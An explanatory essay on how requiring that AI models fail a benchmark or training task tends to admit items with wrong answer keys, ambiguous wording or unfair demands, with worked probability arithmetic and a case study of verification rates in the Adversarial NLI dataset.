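# Requiring tasks that AI models fail, and how the rule selects wrong answer keys

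## Why task authors are asked to write questions that models fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. AI companies also write or buy similar tasks to train their models. For both purposes, it is now common to accept a new question only if current models get it wrong. This rule is meant to keep the questions hard. But it also lets in flawed questions, because a model is also marked wrong when the official answer is mistaken, when the wording has two readings and the author meant the one the model didn't choose, or when the task depends on information the solver wasn't given.

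### Items, answer keys and graders

A benchmark is made up of items, each of which is a question or task together with whatever is needed to mark it. The solver sees the prompt but not the answer key, the stored reference used to mark a response right or wrong. For a sum, the key is a number, and for a photograph, it is a label such as "heron". For a programming task, it is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. A question with a long answer needs a rubric, a list of points that a good response should contain. Keys are produced by people or extracted from existing material by programs, and some are wrong.

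Marking by hand is slow, so most large benchmarks use an automatic grader, a program that takes the response and the answer key and returns a mark. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes code-based graders from model-based ones. A code-based grader may look for an exact string or run tests. A model-based grader is a second language model that decides whether the response matches the key, so it can accept "one half" where the key has "0.5". Neither kind normally checks whether the key is true, so the mark only shows whether the response agrees with the key. That is the same as being correct only if the key is right and the question is clear and fair.

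Suppose the prompt is "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20?" and the key is 210. A model gets a 1 for answering 210 and a 0 for answering 200. Its score on the benchmark is its average mark over, say, a thousand such items.

The same item can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the grader returns a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for anything else, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make rewarded attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that for mathematics problems the model has to give its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule can check it without anyone reading the reasoning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups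 that build training tasks, found that customers use the same tasks for both reinforcement learning and benchmarking. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training tasks were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks.

### What a solved question no longer provides

A benchmark is useful while models get different scores on it. If one model scores 96% on a test of 1,000 questions and another scores 97%, the difference has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points from the random choice of questions, so the one-point gap could easily be chance. On 1,000 harder questions, the same models might score 40% and 55%. The standard error would then be about 2.2 points, and the 15-point gap would clearly show which model is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated once the top models are statistically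 indistinguishable and close to the highest score that any model reaches. By that measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated.

AI models can improve quickly on a benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, the pass rate of the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians collected in the spring of 2026. The best model solved 44 of them in May, on a single attempt. By late September the best model solved 91, though by then the models could search the web and run code. People who write benchmarks want them to last, and the obvious way to achieve this is to leave out tasks that models can already do. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues,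 2025), a well-known set of expert questions, took this approach.

However, when a benchmark's makers remove every question that current models can answer, those models all score near the bottom of the scale, and the benchmark separates them about as poorly as a saturated one does. The makers are counting on later models' scores to spread out as they rise.

Training supplies the other reason for requiring failure, and here one can work out exactly why an easy task is worthless. A widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets a number, its advantage:

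advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely. Say the model tries a task 16 times and succeeds 4 times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training pushes the model towards whatever the four successful attempts had in common. If all 16 attempts succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The task then adds nothing to the update, and the compute used on it is wasted.

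The same holds if all 16 fail. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) call the share of attempts that the grader marks correct the pass rate, *p*, and use the variance of the reward, *p*(1 − *p*), as a guide to how much a model can learn from a task. The variance is 0 when all attempts fail or all pass, and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when half pass. Similarly, *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) points out that psychometricians (specialists in educational and psychological testing) have long considered a test item useless for telling examinees apart if every examinee passes it or every examinee fails it.

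A task also becomes less useful for training as the model improves. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on training a language model, describes filtering the training data again between major stages, using the current version of the model, to drop tasks it now solves too reliably. Developers therefore keep needing new tasks that models fail, because each stronger model reliably solves more of the existing ones.

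Both arguments allow tasks that models sometimes solve. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks to be challenging but possible, and several named a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggestion was to discard a task once its pass rate reached about 70%. But measuring a pass rate of 2% takes many attempts, and task authors are usually told simply to try the question on specified models and change it if the models get it right.

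### The basic protocol

Projects differ in the details, but most follow roughly the same steps.

1. An author drafts a question and its answer key.
2. One or more chosen models attempt the question, and a grader compares their responses with the key.
3. If the models do too well, the author revises the question or drops it. If enough of them get it wrong, it goes forward.
4. Reviewers, usually specialists in the subject, check the question and the key.
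5. The organisers accept what the reviewers approve.

The acceptance rule in step 3 is a failure screen, which keeps an item only if one or more chosen models get it wrong. An item that passes the screen is called a survivor.

In the Leipzig mathematicians' process, a contributor entered a question and its answer, five models tried the question, and a language model compared their answers with the contributor's. The question could proceed only if at most three of the five matched. The contributor had to write out a full solution only after the question passed this test. Stump and colleagues report that writing the solution exposed a mistake in several cases.

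Other benchmarks use stricter or looser screens, or reward contributors for writing harder questions. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science problems, discarded some tasks because OpenAI's internal models had solved them. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, lets contributors see whether models answer a draft correctly and gives them more points for a question that more of the leading models get wrong. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests judgment on business decisions, grades responses against a checklist of facts. A question qualifies if a model's responses satisfy no more than 60% of the checklist on average over five attempts.

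Specialists review questions only after models have tried them, because a model can attempt a question in minutes for little money, while a specialist's time is expensive and hard to find. It therefore makes sense for specialists to review only the questions that models failed, but those questions are not a fair sample of what the authors wrote.

Authors usually make more than one attempt. *EuroExec* required its task authors to rewrite the question, the checklist or both until an automatic response no longer satisfied the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. Many of those rewrites presumably made the question harder. But rewriting only the checklist changes what counts as a good answer without making the question harder. That may be an improvement if the first checklist was too generous, but it may also cause a right answer to be marked wrong, and the task would pass the screen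 either way. The models' replies can also help an author. Many of the Leipzig contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading them.

### Three ways for a competent model to "fail"

An item is defective if it has a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or an unfair demand. The examples below are invented and deliberately easy, so that the defect is the only reason a model would fail them.

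A wrong key is an answer key that gives an incorrect answer to the question as written. Suppose a question asks, "How many of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6?" The author adds the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6 and stores 41 as the key. But this counts the 8 multiples of 12 twice, so the right answer is 33. When a competent model answers 33, the grader gives it a 0 because the answer doesn't match the key, and the model appears to the author to have miscounted.

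An item is ambiguous if competent readers can interpret it in more than one way but its key accepts only one. For example, the answer to "How many days are there between 3 March and 10 March?" is 7 if the reader counts the time from one date to the other, and 6 if the reader counts only the days strictly between them. If the key is 6, a model that answers 7 scores 0 even though it has made no mistake in arithmetic or English. To prevent this, the Leipzig organisers told contributors that models should not fail merely through a misreading, such as taking a variable called π for the number π.

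An unfair item rests on a false premise or requires something that the solver is not told and cannot reasonably infer. For example, a programming task might have the prompt "Write a script that removes duplicate rows from customers.csv and saves the result." The hidden tests require a file named customers_clean.csv, a name the prompt never mentions. A model that removes the duplicates correctly but saves the result as output.csv fails every test.

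The fault in this last example has also occurred in a real benchmark. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found tests that assumed a particular location for a script when the task had not specified one. Its engineers also found a grader on another benchmark that rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". Requiring six decimal places is fair only if the prompt states the requirement.

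Unfairness is the hardest of the three kinds to judge. Every prompt leaves something out, and a good programmer fills many of the gaps by looking at how the surrounding code is written. When OpenAI checked a coding benchmark for underspecified prompts, it gave its reviewing agents access to the code around each task so that they could distinguish gaps a solver could fill from gaps nobody could. Careful reviewers may still disagree about a particular case.

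A failure screen cannot distinguish the three invented items from a sound question that is beyond the model, because they all score 0 and the screen uses only the score. A sound question survives only if the models cannot answer it, so fewer sound questions get through as models improve. But the item with the key of 41 survives because the model can count, so a better model will not remove it. Anthropic concludes that, with the strongest current models, a task that they never pass in many attempts is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent."

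If 5 in 100 draft questions are defective, the share among the questions that models fail might be 6 in 100, which a careful reader could ignore. It might also be 50 in 100, and then half of the questions that seem too hard for models would be marked incorrectly. How large has the effect been where people have checked, and can questions be kept hard without letting the defective ones in?

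## The arithmetic of keeping only what models get wrong

Let *p* be the base error rate, the share of defective items among all drafts. Let *w* be the probability that a defective draft survives the failure screen, and *r* the probability that a sound draft does. Then a fraction *pw* of all drafts are defective and survive, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*r* are sound and survive. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the share of defective items among survivors is:

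survivor error rate = *pw* ÷ (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

Suppose authors write 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are defective, and the screen uses a single model. The model matches the key on 5% of the defective drafts, through luck or by making the author's mistake, so an average of 47.5 survive. If the model solves 80% of the 950 sound drafts, the other 190 also survive. The screen therefore passes 237.5 drafts, 20% of which are defective.

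The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds of a defect among survivors = odds among drafts × (*w* ÷ *r*)

The odds that a draft is defective are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A defective draft is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 times as likely to survive as a sound one, so the odds among survivors are 4.75 to 19, or 1 to 4, which is the same 20% as before.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study of image benchmarks, Guo (2026) expresses the survivor error rate in a third way, as *pw* ÷ *f*, where *f* is the share of all drafts that survive. This version is useful because organisers can count *f*. Since *w* is at most 1, the survivor error rate is at most *p* ÷ *f*. If 5% of drafts are defective and 9.5% of drafts survive, at most 53% of the survivors are defective.

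### Better models, worse survivors

Now keep the authors and the rule as they are, and replace the model with a better one.

| Sound drafts the model solves | *w* ÷ *r* | Sound survivors | Defective survivors | Survivor error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 190 | 47.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 19 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 95 | 9.5 | 47.5 | 83% |

For a given number of drafts, the question writers make as many mistakes in the last row as in the first, and the same number of those mistakes get through, but far fewer sound questions survive. To collect 1,000 sound survivors, the organisers need about 5,300 drafts in the first row and also keep 250 defective items. In the last row they need about 105,000 drafts and keep 5,000 defective items.

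Real models show the same trend. Guo found that the more accurate a single classifier is, the larger the share of the images it gets wrong that have wrong labels, from 18% for an early network to 42% for the most accurate. Leading models now solve most of the sound problems in physics, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 63% of the apparent errors that its experts audited to flaws in the benchmarks.

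This also happens in benchmarks built without a failure screen, because the questions a model gets wrong are the ones that would survive a screen using that model. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, ran many models on samples from fifteen older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model failed. In SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, 30 of 300 questions were flawed, and these caused 77% of the models' errors. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 27 of 300 were flawed and caused 48% of the errors.

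The GSM8K result shows that the rule can concentrate wrong answer keys even when *w* is low, if *r* is much lower. Models made 10.1 errors on average before the cleaning and 5.2 afterwards, so a typical model was marked wrong on about 5 of the 27 flawed questions, which puts *w* near 18%. It failed only about 2% of the sound questions, so *w* ÷ *r* was between 9 and 10. That ratio raises a base error rate of 9% to a survivor error rate of about half.

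The running example's *w* of 95% is at the high end of measured values. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected flawed questions and keys in Humanity's Last Exam. On those items, leading models had matched the original key only 8 to 20% of the time, so *w* was roughly 80 to 92%. That probably overstates *w* for fresh drafts, because these items had already passed a failure screen when the exam's makers collected them. For image classifiers, the median *w* in Guo's data was 53%. With *w* at 50%, the three survivor error rates in the table would be about 12%, 34% and 72%. Halving *w* lowers the error rate, but a strong model can reduce *r* by a factor of 20, which raises it by more.

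### Adding a reviewer

Suppose the reviewer who checks the survivors catches 80% of the defective items and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. If the model solves 95% of sound drafts, the reviewer passes 9.5 of the 47.5 defective survivors and 42.75 of the 47.5 sound ones, which lowers the error rate from 50% to about 18%. If the model solves 99%, the reviewer passes 9.5 defective items and 8.55 sound ones, which lowers the error rate from 83% to about 53%.

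The reviewer multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. With the weakest model in the table, this nearly cancels the screen's effect, bringing the 20% back down to about 5%. With the strongest, the screen multiplies the odds by 95, so one reviewer still leaves a defect rate of 53%. A second reviewer of the same quality would reduce that to about 20%, but only if the two don't tend to miss the same defects.

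The 80% is higher than the catch rate in one small test. Guo had a volunteer label images whose correct labels were known. The volunteer caught 10 of 14 wrong labels (71%) and rejected none of the correct ones. A reviewer with those rates would reduce the 50% share of wrong keys to 22% and the 83% share to 59%.

This arithmetic assumes that defects which fool models are no harder for reviewers to see than other defects. A team would normally estimate its reviewers' catch rate on ordinary drafts, perhaps by planting errors, and then apply that rate to items that have already passed the screen. In the running example, the screen can't throw that estimate off by much, because it removes only 2.5 of the 50 defective drafts. A reviewer who would catch 40 of the 50 must still catch at least 37.5 of the remaining 47.5, or 79%. But with *w* at 53%, the catch rate among the defective drafts that pass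 could be as low as 62%, if the reviewer would have caught all the ones that the screen removed.

The bigger danger is that ordinary drafts are easier to check than the survivors. A reviewer can find the mistake in the question about multiples of 4 or 6 by counting again, but finding a similar mistake in a research problem means solving the problem. The reviewer also knows from the start that several strong models disagree with the key, which would be true of a very hard sound question too. The 47.5 sound survivors are the hardest 5% of the sound drafts, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of all sound drafts may reject far more of these. If the reviewer catches half of the defective survivors and rejects 40% of the sound ones, the error rate falls only from 50% to 45%.

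### Requiring more models or more attempts to fail

An organiser who wants harder questions can require several models to fail. The effect depends on whether they fail on the same sound questions. For two models with failure rates *a* and *b*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this identity:

joint failure rate = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*))√(*b*(1 − *b*))

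Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. If the models fail on 10% and 5% of questions, both fail on 0.5% when their errors are independent, and on 5% when the weaker model also fails every question the better one fails.

In the running example, two models might each solve 80% of the 950 sound drafts. If their failures are independent, both fail on 4% of the sound drafts, and 38 survive. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 12%, and 114 survive. If they fail on identical questions, the second model changes nothing, and 190 survive. If, for simplicity, both models match the key on the same few defective drafts, 47.5 defective drafts survive in every case, and the survivor error rate is 56%, 29% or 20%, respectively. Correlated failures therefore reduce how much the second model raises the error rate, because the two models tend to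 fail on the same sound questions.

Different models plausibly match the same wrong keys, since they share many wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, the models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

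With three or more models, knowing how each pair behaves isn't enough. Take four questions and three models. In one case, the first question defeats nobody and each of the others defeats a different pair of models. In another, the first question defeats all three models and each of the others defeats one. In both cases every model fails two questions and every pair fails exactly one together, yet the number that all three fail is zero in one case and one in the other. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result and proposes a simple model of joint failure. A fraction *s* of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability *a*. The share that all *m* models fail is then:

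*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*<sup>*m*</sup>

As *m* grows, this falls to *s* but no lower. The next table compares independent failures with a case in which all models fail the same 4% of the sound drafts. In both cases, each model fails 20% of the sound drafts overall, and 47.5 defective drafts survive throughout the table.

| Models that must all fail | Sound survivors if failures are independent | Survivor error rate | Sound survivors if 4% defeat every model | Survivor error rate |
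|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 20% | 190 | 20% |
| 2 | 38 | 56% | 63 | 43% |
| 3 | 7.6 | 86% | 42 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 99% | 38 | 55% |

So the questions that a large panel of models all fail may include sound ones as well as defective ones. The number of sound questions too hard for every model is hard to measure, because a wrong key also makes every model fail. Chen found that all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, about two and a half times the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% is an upper limit on the share of problems that were sound but too hard for all the models.

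Answer format also affects how many questions all the models fail. When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions with answer options, they didn't all fail any one question. With the options removed, they all failed the same 10 of 79. In a large panel, at least one model will usually choose the keyed option, whether or not the key is right. At least one of 15 models chose the keyed answer on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, so a rule requiring all 15 to fail would keep 1.6% of them. By the *p* ÷ *f* limit, a base error rate of 1% could then account for more than 60% of the questions kept.

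Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A sound question that a model solves half the time has a 50% chance of surviving one attempt but only a 6% chance of surviving four, while a question with a wrong key usually survives all four. But attempts by one model are even less independent than attempts by different models, so a long run of failures is weaker evidence than it looks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can carry out long chains of requests to other software, ran 19 models five times on each type of task. If all 95 attempts were independent, a complete failure would rule out (at 95% confidence) a success rate above about 3% per attempt. If only the models are treated as independent, the same result is compatible with up to a 14.6% chance that a model succeeds at least once in five tries. The models come from only about seven separate training pipelines, and treating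 only those as independent raises the figure to 34.8%. *APIFlow-Bench* concludes that such a screen "nominates and does not prove," so someone still has to find out why the models failed.

### Authors who revise until the model fails

So far, the screen has only selected from a fixed pool of drafts. But many authors, including *EuroExec*'s, test their questions on a live model as they write and revise them, usually with the aim of making it fail. This is called model-in-the-loop authoring.

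If every new version were another random draft, authors who kept trying would get more items accepted, but the same share would be defective. With the model that solves 95% of sound drafts, a thousand authors who each try once produce 95 accepted items, half of them defective. If they all keep going until they succeed, which takes 10 or 11 tries on average, they produce 1,000 accepted items, and half are still defective.

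The calculation changes when authors revise a question instead of drawing random drafts. Suppose an author starts with a sound question that the model solves. Each change has a 12% chance of making it too hard for the model while keeping it sound, and a 4% chance of introducing a defect that gets the model marked wrong. After any other change, the model still gets it right and the author tries again. Of the questions that eventually pass, 4 in 16, or 25%, are defective, even though they all started sound. If a stronger model reduces the 12% to 2%, the defective share rises to 4 in 6, or 67%, and the average number of changes rises from about 6 to about 17. The defective share no longer depends on the error rate of the first drafts, but on how often a change produces a defect compared with how often it produces real difficulty.

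As models improve, it becomes easier to get a task accepted through a mistake in its answer key than through real difficulty. A specialist may need days to think of a step that a leading model can't manage, but can easily make an error such as forgetting to subtract an overlap. Even an honest, careful author who makes twenty attempts and stops at the first one that the model fails has selected for whatever makes models fail, including the author's own errors. A different answer from the model may be a sign that the key is wrong, but it is also the result the author was hoping for.

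Payment can strengthen this effect. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short passages either with or without a model to fool. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Those with a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it every time doubled their pay. "Wrong" meant the model's answer overlapped too little with the words the worker had highlighted as the answer, so highlighting the wrong words could earn the bonus too. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a worker's questions if at least a fifth of the checked ones failed. This would remove the worst workers but leave most of the occasional mistakes by the others.

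In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), workers looked at a photograph and asked a live model questions about it until it failed, which took about five tries. They claimed to have fooled it with 43.7% of their questions, but independent annotators confirmed only 37.7%, leaving about one claim in seven unconfirmed. That share is modest, but the model was weak by today's standards and workers could easily find sound questions that it failed.

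Question writers also adapt to the particular model they are trying to fool. On the finished benchmark, the model that the workers had targeted scored about 10%, while a model with the same architecture but a different random starting point in training scored about 27%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the workers had partly fitted their questions to one model's quirks, though they note that the other models may also have benefited from being tuned on part of the new benchmark. If the first explanation is right, some of the sound questions will stop being hard when another model is tested, while questions with wrong keys will still look hard.

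### Where the effect is small, or reversed

When the sound drafts are so hard that models fail nearly all of them, *w* ÷ *r* is close to 1 and the screen barely changes the error rate. If the model in the running example solved only 10% of the sound drafts, 855 of them would survive with the 47.5 defective ones, and the survivor error rate would be 5.3%. The corrected items from Humanity's Last Exam are closer to this case than to the table's last row. After Zhai and colleagues repaired them, the models answered only 43 to 52% correctly. Each model's failure rate on the original items was only 1.6 to 1.8 times its failure rate on the repaired ones, a ratio that would turn a base error rate of 5% into 8 or 9%. The ratio would be larger for easier drafts or stronger models.

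A screen can also become stricter without becoming more selective for wrong labels. Guo replayed an image benchmark's screen with the classifier choosing among either 1,000 labels or 200. With 200, the share of images that survived fell from 6.9% to 2.3%, but 24% of the survivors had wrong labels, slightly less than the 28% with 1,000. The classifier matched an image's given label more often, whether or not that label was correct, so fewer correctly labeled and fewer wrongly labeled images survived.

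The effect is also small when there are few defects. Vendrow and colleagues checked 270 high-school mathematics questions and found only 2 flawed ones, which caused about 5% of the models' errors. If 1 draft in 1,000 is defective, the survivor error rate is only about 9%, even with the strongest model in the running example.

Finally, the screen removes a defective item if the model makes the same mistake as the author. A weak model may also add 25 and 16 and answer 41, which matches the wrong key, and the organisers drop the question as too easy. If 90% of the defective drafts were like this, 5 of the 50 would survive along with the 190 sound ones, and the error rate would fall from 5% to 2.6%. A better model avoids the author's mistake, so for questions of this kind it raises *w* and lowers *r*.

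Shared mistakes also hide defects from people who inspect only the questions that models fail. If all the models read an ambiguous question the way its author did, their answers match the key and nobody inspects it. Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds for this reason.

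## Adversarial NLI: human checks on examples that fooled the model

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, asking other people is one way to find out which is wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial NLI* for every example in which a writer seemed to have fooled their model. About half the time, the people they asked did not confirm the writer's answer.

The dataset tests natural language inference (NLI). A solver reads a short text, called the context, and a statement, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the context entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). For example, the context "Ana has two brothers and no sisters" entails "Ana has a brother", contradicts "Ana is an only child" and leaves open whether her brothers are older than she is. The answer key for each example is one of these three labels.

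By 2019, models scored about 90% on the two main NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, partly by relying on habits in how the hypotheses were phrased. Nie and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone, and it still got 72% on SNLI and 62% on MultiNLI, where guessing would get about 33%. They wanted a harder dataset that would stay difficult for longer.

### Writing against a live model

A writer recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk received a context and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis for which that label was correct but which the model would label differently. For example, one context described melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, and the target label was contradiction. The writer wrote that melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The model labelled this entailment, so the writer had apparently succeeded, and then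 had to explain the example.

After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried another hypothesis, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. The average number of tries was 3.4 in the first round and 6.4 in the other two.

Each example that appeared to fool the model then went to two other workers, the verifiers, who chose labels themselves. If both chose the target label, the example passed. If they differed, a third verifier broke the tie. The melee example passed this way, with votes for contradiction, neutral and contradiction. When two verifiers agreed on another label, they overruled the writer, and the example could go only into the training set. Nie and colleagues discarded examples on which the verifiers reached no agreement. Writers earned a bonus only if the model failed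 and the verifiers confirmed the label, whereas in the question-writing experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, the bonus depended on the model's answer.

There were three rounds, and the examples from each one helped to train the next opponent.

- **Round 1** used short Wikipedia passages. The opponent was BERT-Large, a language model that Google released in 2018, trained here on SNLI and MultiNLI.
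- **Round 2** used new Wikipedia passages. The opponent was RoBERTa-Large, a stronger model of the same type, which also trained on the first round's examples and on a fact-checking dataset called FEVER.
- **Round 3** added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides. The opponent was RoBERTa-Large again, with the second round's examples added to its training.

In the last two rounds, the writers faced several copies of RoBERTa, each trained from a different random starting point. The system picked one at random for each attempt, which made it harder to exploit the quirks of a single copy. Even so, the RoBERTa versions trained for those rounds scored only 19% on the second round's test set and 20% on the third's. BERT, a weaker model, scored about 33% on both after training on the same earlier rounds. Some of the difficulty was therefore specific to the model the writers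 were trying to fool, a problem that Phang and colleagues later studied.

### About half of the apparent successes failed the check

Nie and colleagues report two error rates for the model. The first counts every hypothesis for which the model gave a label other than the target. The second, the validated model error rate, counts only the errors where verifiers confirmed the target label. The later platform Dynabench also used the validated rate. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

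| Round | Model error rate before the check | Validated model error rate | Apparent successes not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 51% |
| 3, Wikipedia texts only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 53% |
| All rounds | 18.54% | 9.52% | 49% |

The Wikipedia rows use the same kind of text in all three rounds, so they can be compared. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of all hypotheses to 6.9%, a drop of 62%, while unconfirmed errors fell from 11.4% to 7.9%, a drop of 31%. This is roughly what one would expect if a better model solves more of the sound examples but is still marked wrong on most of the defective ones. It isn't a clean test, though, because the number of permitted tries and the writers' pay also went up after the first round.

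The unconfirmed 49% probably includes some sound examples. Writers trying to fool a model will produce many hypotheses that are easy to misread, and verifiers will get some of them wrong. In one case, the context described the assassination of a journalist, and the hypothesis was that another individual had "laid waste to" him. Both verifiers accepted this as entailed, but a verifier who read the idiom differently could easily have chosen neutral. Verifiers can also confirm a wrong label, and the 49% doesn't include those mistakes.

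These figures also don't show how much the failure screen raised the error rate, because nobody verified the hypotheses that the model labelled as intended, so the base error rate is unknown. SNLI is a rough comparison because its writers weren't trying to fool a model. Individual checkers there chose the author's label 85.8% of the time. With checkers that reliable, a rule requiring two votes out of three would reject between about 5% and 16% of examples, depending on how often the checkers disagree with the author on the same examples. The 49% is at least three times as high. Longer texts and deliberately tricky writing must explain some of the gap, and the screen plausibly explains much of the rest.

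Agreement among the verifiers looks normal in the finished development and test sets. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.68 and 0.72 in each round, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. But these sets contain only examples that had passed the check, so the figures are weak evidence of the quality of what the writers submitted.

### The training examples that nobody checked

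The development and test sets, which researchers use to tune and score models, contain 3,200 examples each, and verifiers confirmed every label. Most of the 162,865 training examples had no such check. The training set includes some confirmed model errors, the examples on which verifiers overruled the writer, and, without verification, the hypotheses that the model labelled as the writer intended. The published error rates imply that this last group makes up at least about 85% of the training set, and confirmed model errors only about 6 or 7%.

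A failure screen would therefore have thrown out most of the unchecked examples as too easy. Since the model and the writer agreed on the label, wrong labels are probably rarer among them than among the unconfirmed examples that fooled the model, though a label is still wrong where both made the same mistake.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that there is "probably some room for improvement" in the training set, but they argue that examples written against a model can be useful even if they didn't fool it and nobody verified them. They also argue that the game gave writers a better incentive to do good work. When they replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with an equal number of the new examples, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45% to 73% on the first round's development set and from 27% to 42% on the third round's, while its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI barely changed. RoBERTa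 trained on the new examples alone also reached about 86% on MultiNLI, which would be very unlikely if most of the training labels were wrong.

In another experiment, though, Adversarial NLI compared training on equal amounts of confirmed model errors and unverified examples, and found the confirmed errors "much more valuable". In the later rounds, training on the unverified examples gave results no better than chance. This doesn't show that verification made the difference, because the confirmed examples were also harder. Measuring the value of verification alone would require training on the model errors as they stood before the check and again as they stood after it.

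### What a linguist found in the checked examples

For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist with ten years' experience spent several hundred hours marking the kinds of reasoning that each of the 3,200 development examples required.

The first two rounds both used Wikipedia, so differences between them may reflect the change of model. The share of examples that depended on wordplay rose from 2.0% in the first round to 5.7% in the second. The share that depended on negation rose from 5.6% to 9.8%, and the share that required outside facts rose from 19.6% to 25.6%. Examples that depended on rearranged grammar, such as a switch from active to passive, fell from 14.5% to 8.0%. Writers seem to have switched to other tricks after RoBERTa learned from those in the first round.

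Reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages, appeared in 40.8% of examples in the first round, 38.5% in the second and only 20.3% in the third. Williams and colleagues suggest that the small first drop may have occurred because the new model was better with numbers. The large second drop coincided with the new text sources. Across all rounds, numbers mattered in 39.7% of Wikipedia examples and only 3.5% of fiction examples. The Wikipedia figure implies that about 40% of the third round's Wikipedia examples still depended on numbers, so the change of texts probably explains the large drop.

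The linguist also recorded problems with the labels, even though every one of these examples had passed verification.

| Problem | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist disagreed with the label | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| More than one label seemed appropriate | 2.8% | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| Answer was debatable, often a matter of opinion | 3.1% | 6.5% | 10.8% |

One debatable hypothesis was that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* is a humorous film. The context described it as a comic science fiction film, and the model chose entailment, but the answer key was neutral. Debatable examples doubled between the first two rounds, although the text source stayed the same. Perhaps a stronger model pushed writers towards borderline cases. A majority vote doesn't remove such a case if two verifiers share the writer's view.

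Some answer keys were plainly wrong. One context gave a judge's date of death as June 1968, and the hypothesis put his death in the summer of 1978. The model correctly chose contradiction, but the key was neutral. The writer and the verifiers presumably missed the one-digit difference between the years.

It is hard to know how common such errors are. A second linguist independently marked 200 of the examples, and the two flagged none of the same ones as wrongly labeled (their agreement score was slightly below zero). The figures of 2 to 3% are therefore one expert's judgment.

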